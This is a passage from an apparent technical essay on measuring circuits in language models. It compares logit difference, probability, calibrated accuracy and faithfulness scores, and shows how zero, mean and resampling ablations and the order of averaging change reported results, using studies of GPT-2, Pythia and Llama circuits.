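To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". For one prompt, GPT-3 gave this string a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They divide each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and choose the label with the larger result. A review that scores 60% positive then counts as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. (This differs from the more common statistical meaning of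 calibration, which is that a model's confidence should match how often it is right.)

Feng and Steinhardt's correction has the same form, because dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from its logarithm. They estimate the constant from the model's scores on real questions instead of an empty input. This avoids a problem that *Batch Calibration* (2023) found with inputs like "N/A", which are meant to be neutral but can add a bias of their own. In a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, putting "N/A" in both places biases the model towards "yes", apparently because the two strings are identical.

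Using real questions requires a balanced set. If three out of four questions in the worked example were about the second person, the medians would be −2.0 and −0.4. These are the scores the model gives on those questions, so subtracting the medians would leave a tie. Feng and Steinhardt ask about every person in every context, so their set is balanced.

### Whether calibration hides an error

Feng and Steinhardt argue that calibration can't supply the model with answers, because the procedure uses no information about which person goes with which country. If the calibrated answers are right, that information must have come from the model's activations.

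A calibrated accuracy of 100% requires scores that depend on the question. If a model ignored the question, it would give the same two scores whichever person the question named. After calibration subtracted a constant from each answer's score, the same answer would still score higher both times, so the model would be right on exactly one of the two questions. Calibration could change which one, but the average accuracy would stay at 50%.

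But the raw errors are real too, since anyone using the model in the worked example would get the second person's city for both people and would have no medians to correct it with. The model's top candidate is right 50% of the time, although an observer can recover the right answer 100% of the time from its scores over a set of questions. Calibrated accuracy is the better measure of whether the activations encode the pairing, which is what Feng and Steinhardt wanted to know, but it would be misleading as a report of how reliably the model answers.

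They also describe a way to reduce the bias inside the model by giving all the countries' activations the same apparent position. This tests their explanation more directly than subtracting a median, which corrects a shift whatever its cause. If the raw answers improved, that would mean position was responsible for the errors.

Calibration matters even more after an intervention. Suppose an attribute swap reverses the pairing in the worked example, changing *s* to −0.55 but leaving the position bias at 1.05.

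| | LD, first person | LD, second person | Mean LD | Raw accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 50% | 100% |
| After the swap | −1.6 | 0.5 | −0.55 | 50% | 0% |

The swap has exactly the effect the hypothesis predicts, but the model still gives the same two answers. The experiment would look like a failure on raw accuracy, although the mean logit difference and calibrated accuracy both show the reversal.

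### Borrowed binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt also report both mean log probability and calibrated accuracy for an experiment on whether different tasks use the same binding vectors. They start with a capitals prompt containing three people and three countries, and subtract the capitals task's difference vectors so that all three pairs have the same label. Then they add the difference vectors from another task. If accuracy recovers, the other task's vectors work as labels in the capitals task.

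The PARALLEL task uses the same people and countries but lists all the names before all the countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"). In SHAPES, each shape has a colour and the question is which shape has a given colour. In FRUITS, each person has a favourite food. BIOS is the occupation task with short biographies. As controls, Feng and Steinhardt added either nothing ("zeros") or vectors in random directions.

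| Source of the vectors | Calibrated accuracy | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| PARALLEL | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| FRUITS | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| SHAPES | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| BIOS | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| Zeros | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random | 0.31 | −2.15 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. The CAPITALS row should be close to the unedited model's performance, because adding back the subtracted vectors restores the original activations. The PARALLEL vectors therefore recover almost all of the accuracy lost in the zeros row. Both scores support the main claim that vectors from quite different tasks can serve as labels here, though BIOS vectors work poorly.

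Accuracy and mean log probability put 19 of the 21 pairs of rows in the same order. One exception is FRUITS and SHAPES. FRUITS is 9 percentage points more accurate than SHAPES, but its mean log probability is 0.03 lower. On a scale where the zeros row is 0% and the CAPITALS row is 100%, FRUITS recovers 86% of the accuracy and 76% of the log probability, while SHAPES recovers 71% and 80%.

Feng and Steinhardt don't explain this reversal, which may be partly noise. They used 100 contexts with three people each in every evaluation, for a total of 300 questions. If the questions were independent and the log probabilities had a standard deviation of 1, two rows would typically differ by about 0.08 by chance. The same calculation for accuracy gives about 3.5 percentage points, so the accuracy gap is harder to attribute to chance. The log probabilities of FRUITS and SHAPES are probably best treated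 as tied.

Two sets of vectors could easily have really different accuracies but nearly the same mean log probability. Suppose that with FRUITS vectors the right answer had a mean log probability of −0.80 on the 80% of questions that the model got right and −2.85 on the rest. The overall mean would be −1.21. If SHAPES vectors gave −0.90 on the 71% that the model got right and −1.87 on the rest, the overall mean would be −1.18. The model would make fewer errors with FRUITS, but it would give the right answer a lower probability when it erred. This would reduce the mean log probability but not the accuracy, which counts all errors equally.

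Calibration could also contribute, since Feng and Steinhardt apply it to the accuracy but not to the log probabilities. If FRUITS vectors left a stronger bias toward one position in the list, this would lower the mean log probability without affecting calibrated accuracy much. Raw accuracy or the scores of all three answers would help distinguish these explanations.

The other exception is the two controls. Their accuracies are practically the same, but random vectors lower the mean log probability by another 0.29. For a typical question, this makes the right answer about 25% less probable. Again, any explanation is an inference, and at least two are possible.

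Random vectors may shift probability to words outside the three candidate cities. If the model gave all three cities equal probability on every question, the log probabilities would imply that the cities' combined probability was 47% with zeros and 35% with random vectors. Accuracy compares only the candidates, so this shift would not change it.

The other explanation is that random vectors make the model more confident in arbitrary answers. Suppose the three cities share all the probability and the model gives most of it to the same city regardless of the question. The mean log probability of the correct answer would be about −1.87 if that city received 87%, and about −2.17 if it received 92%. Accuracy would be one third in both cases. The total probability of the three cities would distinguish the two explanations, because it falls only under the first.

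### Which token the model uses to recall a fact

Probability and logit difference can support different conclusions about which parts of a model perform a task, even though both are continuous. Zhang and Nanda compared them on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Earlier research had suggested that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token position to their values from the clean prompt, and repeated this across layers and positions.

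They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens if measured by probability, but nearly equal to them if measured by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the two metrics rank them in opposite order. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other numbers of restored layers and in another model, GPT-J.

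They don't say what causes the gap, but the shape of the softmax curve may explain it. On a corrupted prompt, the right answer starts with a low probability, and a small rise in its logit changes that probability little. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the corrupted logit difference is −3, which gives the right answer a probability of 4.7%. Restoring a middle token raises the logit difference by 1 and the probability by 7 percentage points. Restoring the last token raises them by 3 and by 45 percentage points. The last token's effect is therefore 3 times the middle token's when measured by logit difference, but 6.3 times when measured by probability.

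The choice of prompts may also matter. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer on only 49.0% of this dataset. If the right answer has a probability of 5% on the clean prompt, fully restoring the clean behaviour can add at most 5 percentage points to that probability. Such a prompt has little effect on an average of probabilities but can count as much as any other in an average of logit differences, so the two averages may largely reflect different prompts.

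The ratio of 4.33 is therefore a risky measure of how much more work the model does at the last token. Restoring the activations there does bring back much more of the answer's probability. But the logit differences show that the middle tokens also help the model prefer the right city to the wrong one, by an amount that has little effect on probability.

### A harmful head that probability hides

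Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number), that lower the score of the correct name in the IOI task. They called these heads negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda tested whether activation patching would find them.

They corrupted each prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, which changed the right answer. Then they restored one head's clean output at a time and averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

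This procedure detects both harmful heads when the metric is logit difference, but misses head 11.10 when the metric is probability. The average effect on probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027, two standard deviations below the average. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022. The original correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a harmful head had to remove about nine tenths of that probability to be detected.

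Head 11.10 reduced the average probability of the right name by nearly three quarters, from 0.03 to about 0.008. If we treat these averages as the probabilities on a single prompt, the log odds of the right name fell by about 1.3. A helpful head that raised the log odds by the same amount would increase the probability from 0.03 to 0.106, an effect of 0.076, which is almost five standard deviations above the mean. A procedure based on probability would easily detect this helpful head but miss 11.10, a harmful head with an equally large effect on the log odds.

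The corruption method affects how much further the right name's probability can fall. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name's embedding, the right name had an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both harmful heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the metric detected neither head. Logit difference still detected both because it has no lower limit.

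Probability can also miss helpful heads. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and four others stop the model from repeating the subject. In the noise experiment, probability detected none of the name movers and two of the other four heads, while logit difference detected one name mover and three of the others. Logit difference was more sensitive here but still missed three of the seven heads, so a head that goes undetected may be important.

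Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference over probability for this reason. Log probability would also avoid the floor at zero.

### Large effects that change few answers

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report an intervention on GPT-2 small that removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name in the IOI task but changes hardly any answers. They wanted it to change the model's information about which of the two names comes first. Later heads use this information to choose a name, so giving them the wrong order should make the model output the repeated name.

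Their intervention changes only part of an activation. They choose a direction **v** of length 1, measure how far the activations of two prompts extend along it, and replace one value with the other:

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot a_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot a_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The part of the activation orthogonal to **v** stays the same. Makelov and colleagues found some directions by using gradient descent to optimize for making the model behave as if the names had been swapped. They calculated another from the attention scores of the name mover heads.

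They scored each intervention in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}}},$$

averaged over prompts. It is 0% if nothing changes and 100% if the patch removes the model's preference entirely. Above 100%, the preference reverses. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name.

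The last column of this table is a rough estimate of how many answers each average decrease should flip. On Makelov and colleagues' test prompts, the original logit difference averaged about 3.3 and was positive in about 99% of cases. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.42 would fit both figures. The estimate assumes each patch lowers the mean by the stated percentage without changing the spread.

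| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy | Estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% | 1% |
| One direction in feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 100 directions in feed-forward layer 8 | 62% | 13% | 19% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% | 71% |
| One direction in the residual stream, from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% | 61% |
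| One direction in the residual stream, from gradient descent | 140.7% | 74.8% | 83% |
| 100 directions in the residual stream | 190% | 89% | 98% |

The scores rank the interventions in mostly the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between interventions depend heavily on the score used. The single direction in the feed-forward layer removes 46.7% of the logit difference. On an average prompt, that would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a large change, but the right name usually remains more likely than the wrong one, so interchange accuracy is only 4.2%.

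Makelov and colleagues consider the fractional decrease the better measure of a single component. Models often spread one signal over several components. In the IOI circuit, four heads write the order information and three others are its main readers, so changing one of them may not change the answer. They argue that a component that consistently shifts the log odds by half is significant even if it changes no predictions by itself, because three such components together would reliably change the prediction.

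If the effects add up, two components that each have an effect of 46.7% would leave a logit difference of about 0.2, and three would reverse it to about −1.3. An experimenter who tested each component separately by interchange accuracy could dismiss all three. But redundant or backup heads might compensate when several components change at once, so the combined effect needs to be tested directly.

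The 46.7% figure corresponds to a fall of about 1.5 logits on an average prompt, so Wu and colleagues' objection that fractional scores can make a negligible change look large applies less here. Reporting the fall in logits alongside the percentage would answer the objection.

The observed flip rate is below the estimate in every row. A likely reason is that interchange accuracy counts a flip only if the repeated name scores above every other word, not just above the other name. Even without a patch, the right name scores above the wrong one in about 99% of cases but is the model's top prediction in only about 91%. A similar gap could explain the difference between 98% and 89% in the last row.

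Averaging percentages over prompts may also exaggerate the decrease. Suppose nine prompts each lose 60% of their logit difference, and the logit difference on a tenth prompt falls from 0.5 to −2.5, a decrease of 600%. The average decrease is 114%, but only one answer in ten has flipped. Makelov and colleagues say that a value above 100% means the patch makes the model prefer the repeated name more often than not. Neither the average percentage nor the interchange accuracy establishes this. The direction derived from attention scores has a decrease of 111.5%, but the model predicts the repeated name in only 45.1% of cases. Counting the prompts with a negative logit difference would show whether the claim is true.

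A sensitive metric also detects effects that tell us little about how the model normally works. Replacing one direction in feed-forward layer 8 weakens the model's preference for the right name by nearly half, but replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the single-direction patch activates a pathway that the model normally doesn't use for this task. The fractional decrease correctly measures the patch's effect, but we can't tell from it whether the patched direction normally carries the information.

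### Two scores that agree, and a difference in definition

When Dai and colleagues shifted a box's activation along the direction that encodes order, they also measured both logits and answers, and the two broadly agreed. As the shift grew, the logit of the original object fell, while that of each other object rose and then declined, peaking roughly at the step that matched the object's place in the list. The share of answers naming each object followed a similar pattern, so the objects whose logits rose most also tended to become the model's answers.

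This agreement is easier to see because Dai and colleagues tested several sizes of shift. A single small shift might raise an object's logit without making the object the model's answer, and the accuracy and logit scores would then appear to conflict. Testing a series of larger shifts shows whether the answer changes once the logit has risen far enough.

Their "logit difference" is the logit of one object after the intervention minus the logit of the same object before it, rather than the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Like any score based on a single logit, it can rise without any change in the probabilities. It would also stay the same if the intervention changed only the logits of competing answers. Their count of answers guards against both problems.

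*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options and records whether a patch gives the correct option the highest logit. It also measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four. It uses the mean because a component can help by lowering the wrong options' logits without raising the correct one's. The paper says that a "simple logit difference" would overlook this, which is true of the before-and-after difference in one option's logit but not of the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

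Even with this correction, the continuous score and the answer can move in opposite directions. Suppose the correct option has a logit of 5, its main rival has 6 and the other two have 0. A patch leaves the correct option at 5, lowers the rival to 4.5 and raises the other two to 3. The correct option is now the highest, so the patch succeeds when measured by accuracy. But the mean of the four logits has risen from 2.75 to 3.875, so the correct option has fallen by 1.125 relative to the mean. The score falls because the correct option lost ground to two options that were far behind it, even though it overtook the only one ahead.

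## How the score depends on the replacement value and the averaging

To test a proposed circuit, an experimenter usually leaves its components unchanged, replaces the activations of all the others, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The score depends on the replacement values and on how the experimenter averages over prompts, so two experimenters can report very different scores for the same circuit and metric.

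### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two scores for this kind of test. Let *m(C)* be the average of a metric over many prompts when the experimenter keeps circuit *C* and mean-ablates everything else. *M* stands for the full model, ∅ for an empty circuit (the experimenter ablates everything), and *C̄* for everything outside the circuit. The scores are

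$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness and completeness have the same form as the normalised patching score, with the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it performs as well alone as the full model. It has a completeness of 0, because without it the rest of the model performs no better than the fully ablated model. Confusingly, a *low* completeness score means that the circuit is complete.

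Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated model has 1. If the circuit alone gives 3.4 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8 and its completeness is 0.1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.8 could do the task by itself, but removing it would only lower the model's logit difference from 4 to 3.4.

Arora and colleagues use these scores for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong forms of a verb, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". Circuits of about 200 feed-forward neurons scored close to the ideal values of 1 and 0.

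For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used a simpler score that leaves out the baseline and divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. This changes little if the fully ablated model's logit difference is close to zero. Omitting the baseline matters more with accuracy, because guessing still produces some right answers. If the full model is right 50% of the time, the fully ablated model 40% and the circuit 44%, the circuit retains 88% of the full model's accuracy, but its faithfulness with the baseline subtracted is only 0.4.

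### The IOI circuit's 87%

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI. They left the outputs of the circuit's attention heads unchanged at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and replaced all other head outputs with their means over the prompts with three unrelated names. They computed a separate mean at each position, using about seven prompts per sentence template.

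Miller and colleagues repeated this test with other choices that seemed equally reasonable:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to compute the means | Higher |
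| Test BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The edge result fits the original claim least well. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, each carrying information from one head to another, but they tested it by ablating nodes. A node-level test leaves a head's output intact for every later component, so the circuit can use connections that its description omits. Miller and colleagues consider the edge-level test at specific positions the best representation of the hypothesis, and in that test the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The missing connections apparently weaken the model's preference on balance, which the circuit's description doesn't account for.

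A score of 150% is therefore no better than one of 50%, because in both cases the circuit's output differs from the model's by half the original logit difference.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. This fits the earlier distinction between deleting information and adding false information, because each resampled prompt supplies specific wrong names.

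The labels ABBA and BABA give the order of the names in a sentence, where A is the correct answer and B is the other name. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to Mary" is a BABA sentence, and swapping the first two names makes it ABBA. Wang and colleagues mixed both kinds in their dataset, so the 87% is an average over both, and the circuit recovers a different share of the logit difference on each.

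Miller and colleagues argue that such choices also affect which circuit the researchers find. If Wang and colleagues had seen scores above 100% or below 0% during their search, they would have trusted the circuit less and might have included different edges.

### Two ways to average a percentage

Averaging is linear but division is not, so dividing two averages gives a different result from averaging many ratios. Here is an example with two prompts:

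| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 138% |

The ratio of the means is 2/2.25, or 89%, and the mean of the ratios is 138%. A reader would conclude from the first number alone that the circuit loses some of the model's preference for the right answer, and from the second alone that it exaggerates that preference.

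The two numbers differ because they weight the prompts differently. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is the full model's logit difference on prompt *i* and *F<sub>i</sub>* is the circuit's, then

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}\right)\frac{F_i}{M_i}.$$

The ratio of the means is thus a weighted average of the same percentages, with weights of 8/9 for prompt 1 and 1/9 for prompt 2. The mean of the ratios gives each prompt a weight of 1/2.

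Weighting prompts equally lets those with small denominators dominate the average, as with the normalised patching score. The circuit misses the model's logit difference by 1 on prompt 1, which changes the percentage by 25 points, while a miss of only 0.5 on prompt 2 changes it by 100 points.

The problem gets worse as the denominator approaches zero. If the full model has a logit difference of 0.01 and the circuit has 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. One such prompt among a thousand would raise the mean of the ratios by 30 percentage points. If the full model instead gives the wrong name a slightly higher logit, for a difference of −0.01, the same circuit scores −30,000%, even though it gives the right answer and the full model doesn't.

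Prompts like these should turn up in any large IOI dataset. A normal distribution with the mean of 3.56 and the estimated standard deviation of 1.45 from earlier would put about 3 prompts in 1,000 within 0.1 logits of zero. Testing more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a larger set is more likely to include a prompt even closer to zero. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

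Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the means, which is much more stable than the mean of the per-prompt ratios. But large errors in opposite directions can still cancel out. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 0 on one and 6 on the other. The circuit recovers 100% by either method of averaging, even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

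The IOI circuit shows a similar pattern. Even apart from the extreme outliers, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50%. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that if a circuit really is the model's mechanism for a task, its score should vary little from prompt to prompt. If the score varies a lot, the researchers may have chosen components whose errors happen to cancel. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

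### Circuits scored by counting answers

Counting correct answers avoids dividing by a tiny logit difference on a single prompt, but the score still depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues show this dependence in two other circuits.

One example is the docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a small four-layer model with no feed-forward blocks. The model reads a Python function and part of its documentation, then predicts which argument the documentation should describe next. Heimersheim and Janiak resampled nodes and counted how often the right argument had the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with means than with resampled activations. Heimersheim and Janiak would therefore have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges, and perhaps more if they had mean-ablated them.

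The score was also low when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at the token positions in its description. They take this as a sign that the circuit also contributes significantly at other positions. As with IOI, the circuit's original description was more specific than the original test.

The other circuit, from work by Nanda and colleagues on Pythia-2.8B, names an athlete's sport. The prompt gives one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then names another athlete. The score is the share of prompts on which the correct sport, which is football, basketball or baseball, ranks above the other two. Ablating the whole model gives chance accuracy with mean activations and zero accuracy with resampled ones, for the reason given earlier.

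When Miller and colleagues restored the circuit but kept everything else resampled, accuracy was still 0%. The circuit may still have narrowed the wrong sport's lead without reversing it, which the logit difference would show. Miller and colleagues also point out that Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not to identify a full circuit, so the result doesn't refute their hypothesis.

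### How the ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the metric. They argue this using a tiny transformer whose algorithm they already know, because a tool called Tracr translated a short program directly into its weights.

In the main example, a two-layer model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Each layer has one attention head, but the model uses only the feed-forward block of the first layer and the attention head of the second. One connection runs directly from the input to that attention head, which uses only the position of each token from it.

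Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Zero ablation removes the position information. The head then can't do its job, so the circuit must include the connection.
- Resampling replaces the information with the same information from another input. The third token is in third place in both, so the head works as before and the circuit doesn't need the connection.

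A mean taken separately at each position would behave like resampling here, because averaging the third position across many prompts still gives the third position. Pooling the mean over all positions would instead give every token the same average position, so the circuit would need the connection. Two experiments that both use "mean ablation" could therefore lead to different conclusions about which circuit is right.

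This ambiguity affected a comparison of automatic search methods. Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on this model and on another compiled model that reverses a sequence. The algorithms used resampling or approximations to it, but the "correct" circuits contained every edge that matters under zero ablation, and none of the three fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues changed the target to the edges that matter under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

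For the same model, zero ablation gives the right circuit if the task includes working out each token's position, and resampling does if it doesn't. Researchers therefore need to decide whether the task includes this before they run the experiment.

The argument is convincing where two ablations preserve different information, but it doesn't explain every difference in the IOI scores. Estimating a mean from 7 prompts instead of 100 makes the estimate noisier but doesn't define another task in any useful sense. Changing the order of averaging and dividing doesn't change the circuit's task either. Experimenters can reduce the noise with more data and report the averaging method, but whether they should use zeros or means depends on what they want to know.

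### Checks with a second replacement value

Some recent papers test whether their conclusions depend on the choice of ablation. So far, comparisons between a circuit and a control have changed less across ablations than the exact scores have.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies six tasks in five models and scores circuits by how much accuracy falls when the researchers set them to zero. Some circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and others consist of individual neurons. The researchers found them with EAP-IG and RelP, two search methods that estimate importance from gradients. An appendix repeats the ablations with mean activations instead of zeros.

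Necessity here is the accuracy lost from ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost from ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Circuits | Necessity with zeros | Necessity with means | Specificity gap with zeros | Specificity gap with means |
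|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The main conclusion holds under both ablations. Ablating a neuron circuit mostly hurts performance on the task it came from, while ablating a circuit of heads and blocks hurts performance on other tasks nearly as much. The accuracy drops under the two ablations were also correlated, at 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits.

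Some individual scores changed more than these averages. For the RelP neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, necessity fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means. But the search method mattered much more than the replacement value. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP lowered the average necessity of circuits of heads and blocks from 0.56 to 0.11, while switching from zeros to means changed it by only 0.03.

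This check changes the replacement value only when testing circuits already found, so it can't show whether a search based on mean ablation would have found the same circuits, which was the problem in the compiled models.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* tests attention heads that help Llama models classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. Its faithfulness score is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when the researchers keep only the selected heads and mean-ablate the others. The paper also reports a "knockout" score, the share of accuracy lost when they ablate the selected heads instead.

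In the 1-billion-parameter model, the circuit kept 81% of the accuracy on Indonesian, while control sets with the same number of other heads kept 39% to 43%. Ablating the circuit removed 53% of the accuracy, and ablating the control sets removed 2% to 14%. On Buginese, a related language with little training data, the circuit kept 103%. The paper suggests that scores can exceed 100% because ablating heads outside the circuit removes noise.

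This faithfulness score has no baseline, so it can be high even when the heads contribute little. Randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit kept 88% of the accuracy on Buginese, but ablating them removed less than 2%. The model was probably not much better than guessing on Buginese before any ablation, so it had little accuracy to lose. Subtracting the accuracy of a fully ablated model would show how much of the 88% came from the heads.

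With zero ablation, the faithfulness scores became more variable. Some sets of heads had high faithfulness even though removing them did little harm. The circuit still had the largest average knockout effect in both the 1-billion and the 3-billion-parameter model, so there was still evidence that these heads matter. The paper therefore treats knockout as the more informative score in this check.

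In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested eight replacement methods. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the counts changed the logit difference between two arbitrary answers, "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct. The experiment was designed only to find which attention heads carry the effect of the symbol counts to the output.

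If Δ is the original change in the logit difference, Δ<sub>abl</sub> is the change that remains after ablation, and Γ is the change produced by patching in mean activations from the other count, their scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

The absolute values penalise overshooting, so recovery is 0.5 whether patching produces 50% or 150% of the original effect. This avoids the main ambiguity in the IOI percentages, but errors on individual prompts can still cancel because Δ and Γ are averages.

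Li and colleagues count a set of heads as a strong result if removal is at least 0.85 and average recovery is at least 0.70. They tested four orderings of the symbols. Depending on the ordering, the lowest removal score across the eight replacement methods was between 0.52 and 0.81, and the lowest recovery score was between 0.57 and 0.84. The heads therefore carried much of the effect under every method. But for every ordering, at least one method gave a removal score below 0.85, so whether the heads carry at least 85% of the effect depends on the replacement.

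The removal score is also more sensitive to error when its denominator, the original effect, is small. In the main experiment, the original effect was only 0.239 logits when all the Bs came first, compared with 3.184 when the symbols were in random order. An error of 0.1 logits would change the removal score by about 0.42 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. In their theoretical analysis, Li and colleagues also find that the possible error in the scores grows as the original effect shrinks.

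In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, whether there was a finding depended on whether activations were replaced with zeros or means. The experiment tried to identify which attention head in layer 12 drives a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words. Each test prompt contained a pair of tokens, a short gap and then the first token again, so the model should predict the second token next.

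| Ablated head | Change in the feature with zeros | Change in the feature with means |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 2 | About 0% | +14% |
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation none of these heads seems to support it, and the largest change is an increase from ablating head 2. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with either method, so the evidence for that link is consistent across the two. These results come from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

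The mean-ablation result does not prove that head 3 is irrelevant. The means came from the same test prompts, which all end with a repeated token, so they could preserve part of any signal from head 3 that a token is a repeat. Averaging over prompts without repeated tokens would better test whether the feature depends on head 3.

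## False effects, missed effects and the controls that reveal them

### A damaged model can look half restored

Suppose an experimenter restores one activation in a corrupted IOI run, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises from −3 to 0. The clean run has a logit difference of 3, so the normalised score is 50%. The activation may have supplied half of the model's preference for "Mary". But the patch may instead have wrecked the computation, so that the model has no preference between two names it now considers very unlikely. A made-up example shows both cases:

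| Run | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | Logit difference | Log probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3 | −0.51 |
| Corrupted | 0.03 | 0.60 | −3 | −3.51 |
| Patched, half restored | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Patched, damaged | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | −6.91 |

Normalising the log probability of "Mary" in the same way gives 77% for the half-restored model and −114% for the damaged one. Accuracy separates the two models only if the correct name must have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. Over many prompts, the logit differences would scatter around zero, so comparing only the two names would give about 50% accuracy for both models. With the whole vocabulary included, the damaged model would almost never be right.

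A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names avoids the false restoration, because its logit difference is already about 0, so a broken model scores 0%. Noising is still ambiguous. If overwriting an activation in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, the model may have lost only the information about which name is right, or it may have lost the ability to produce a sensible word.

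### Activations the model never produces

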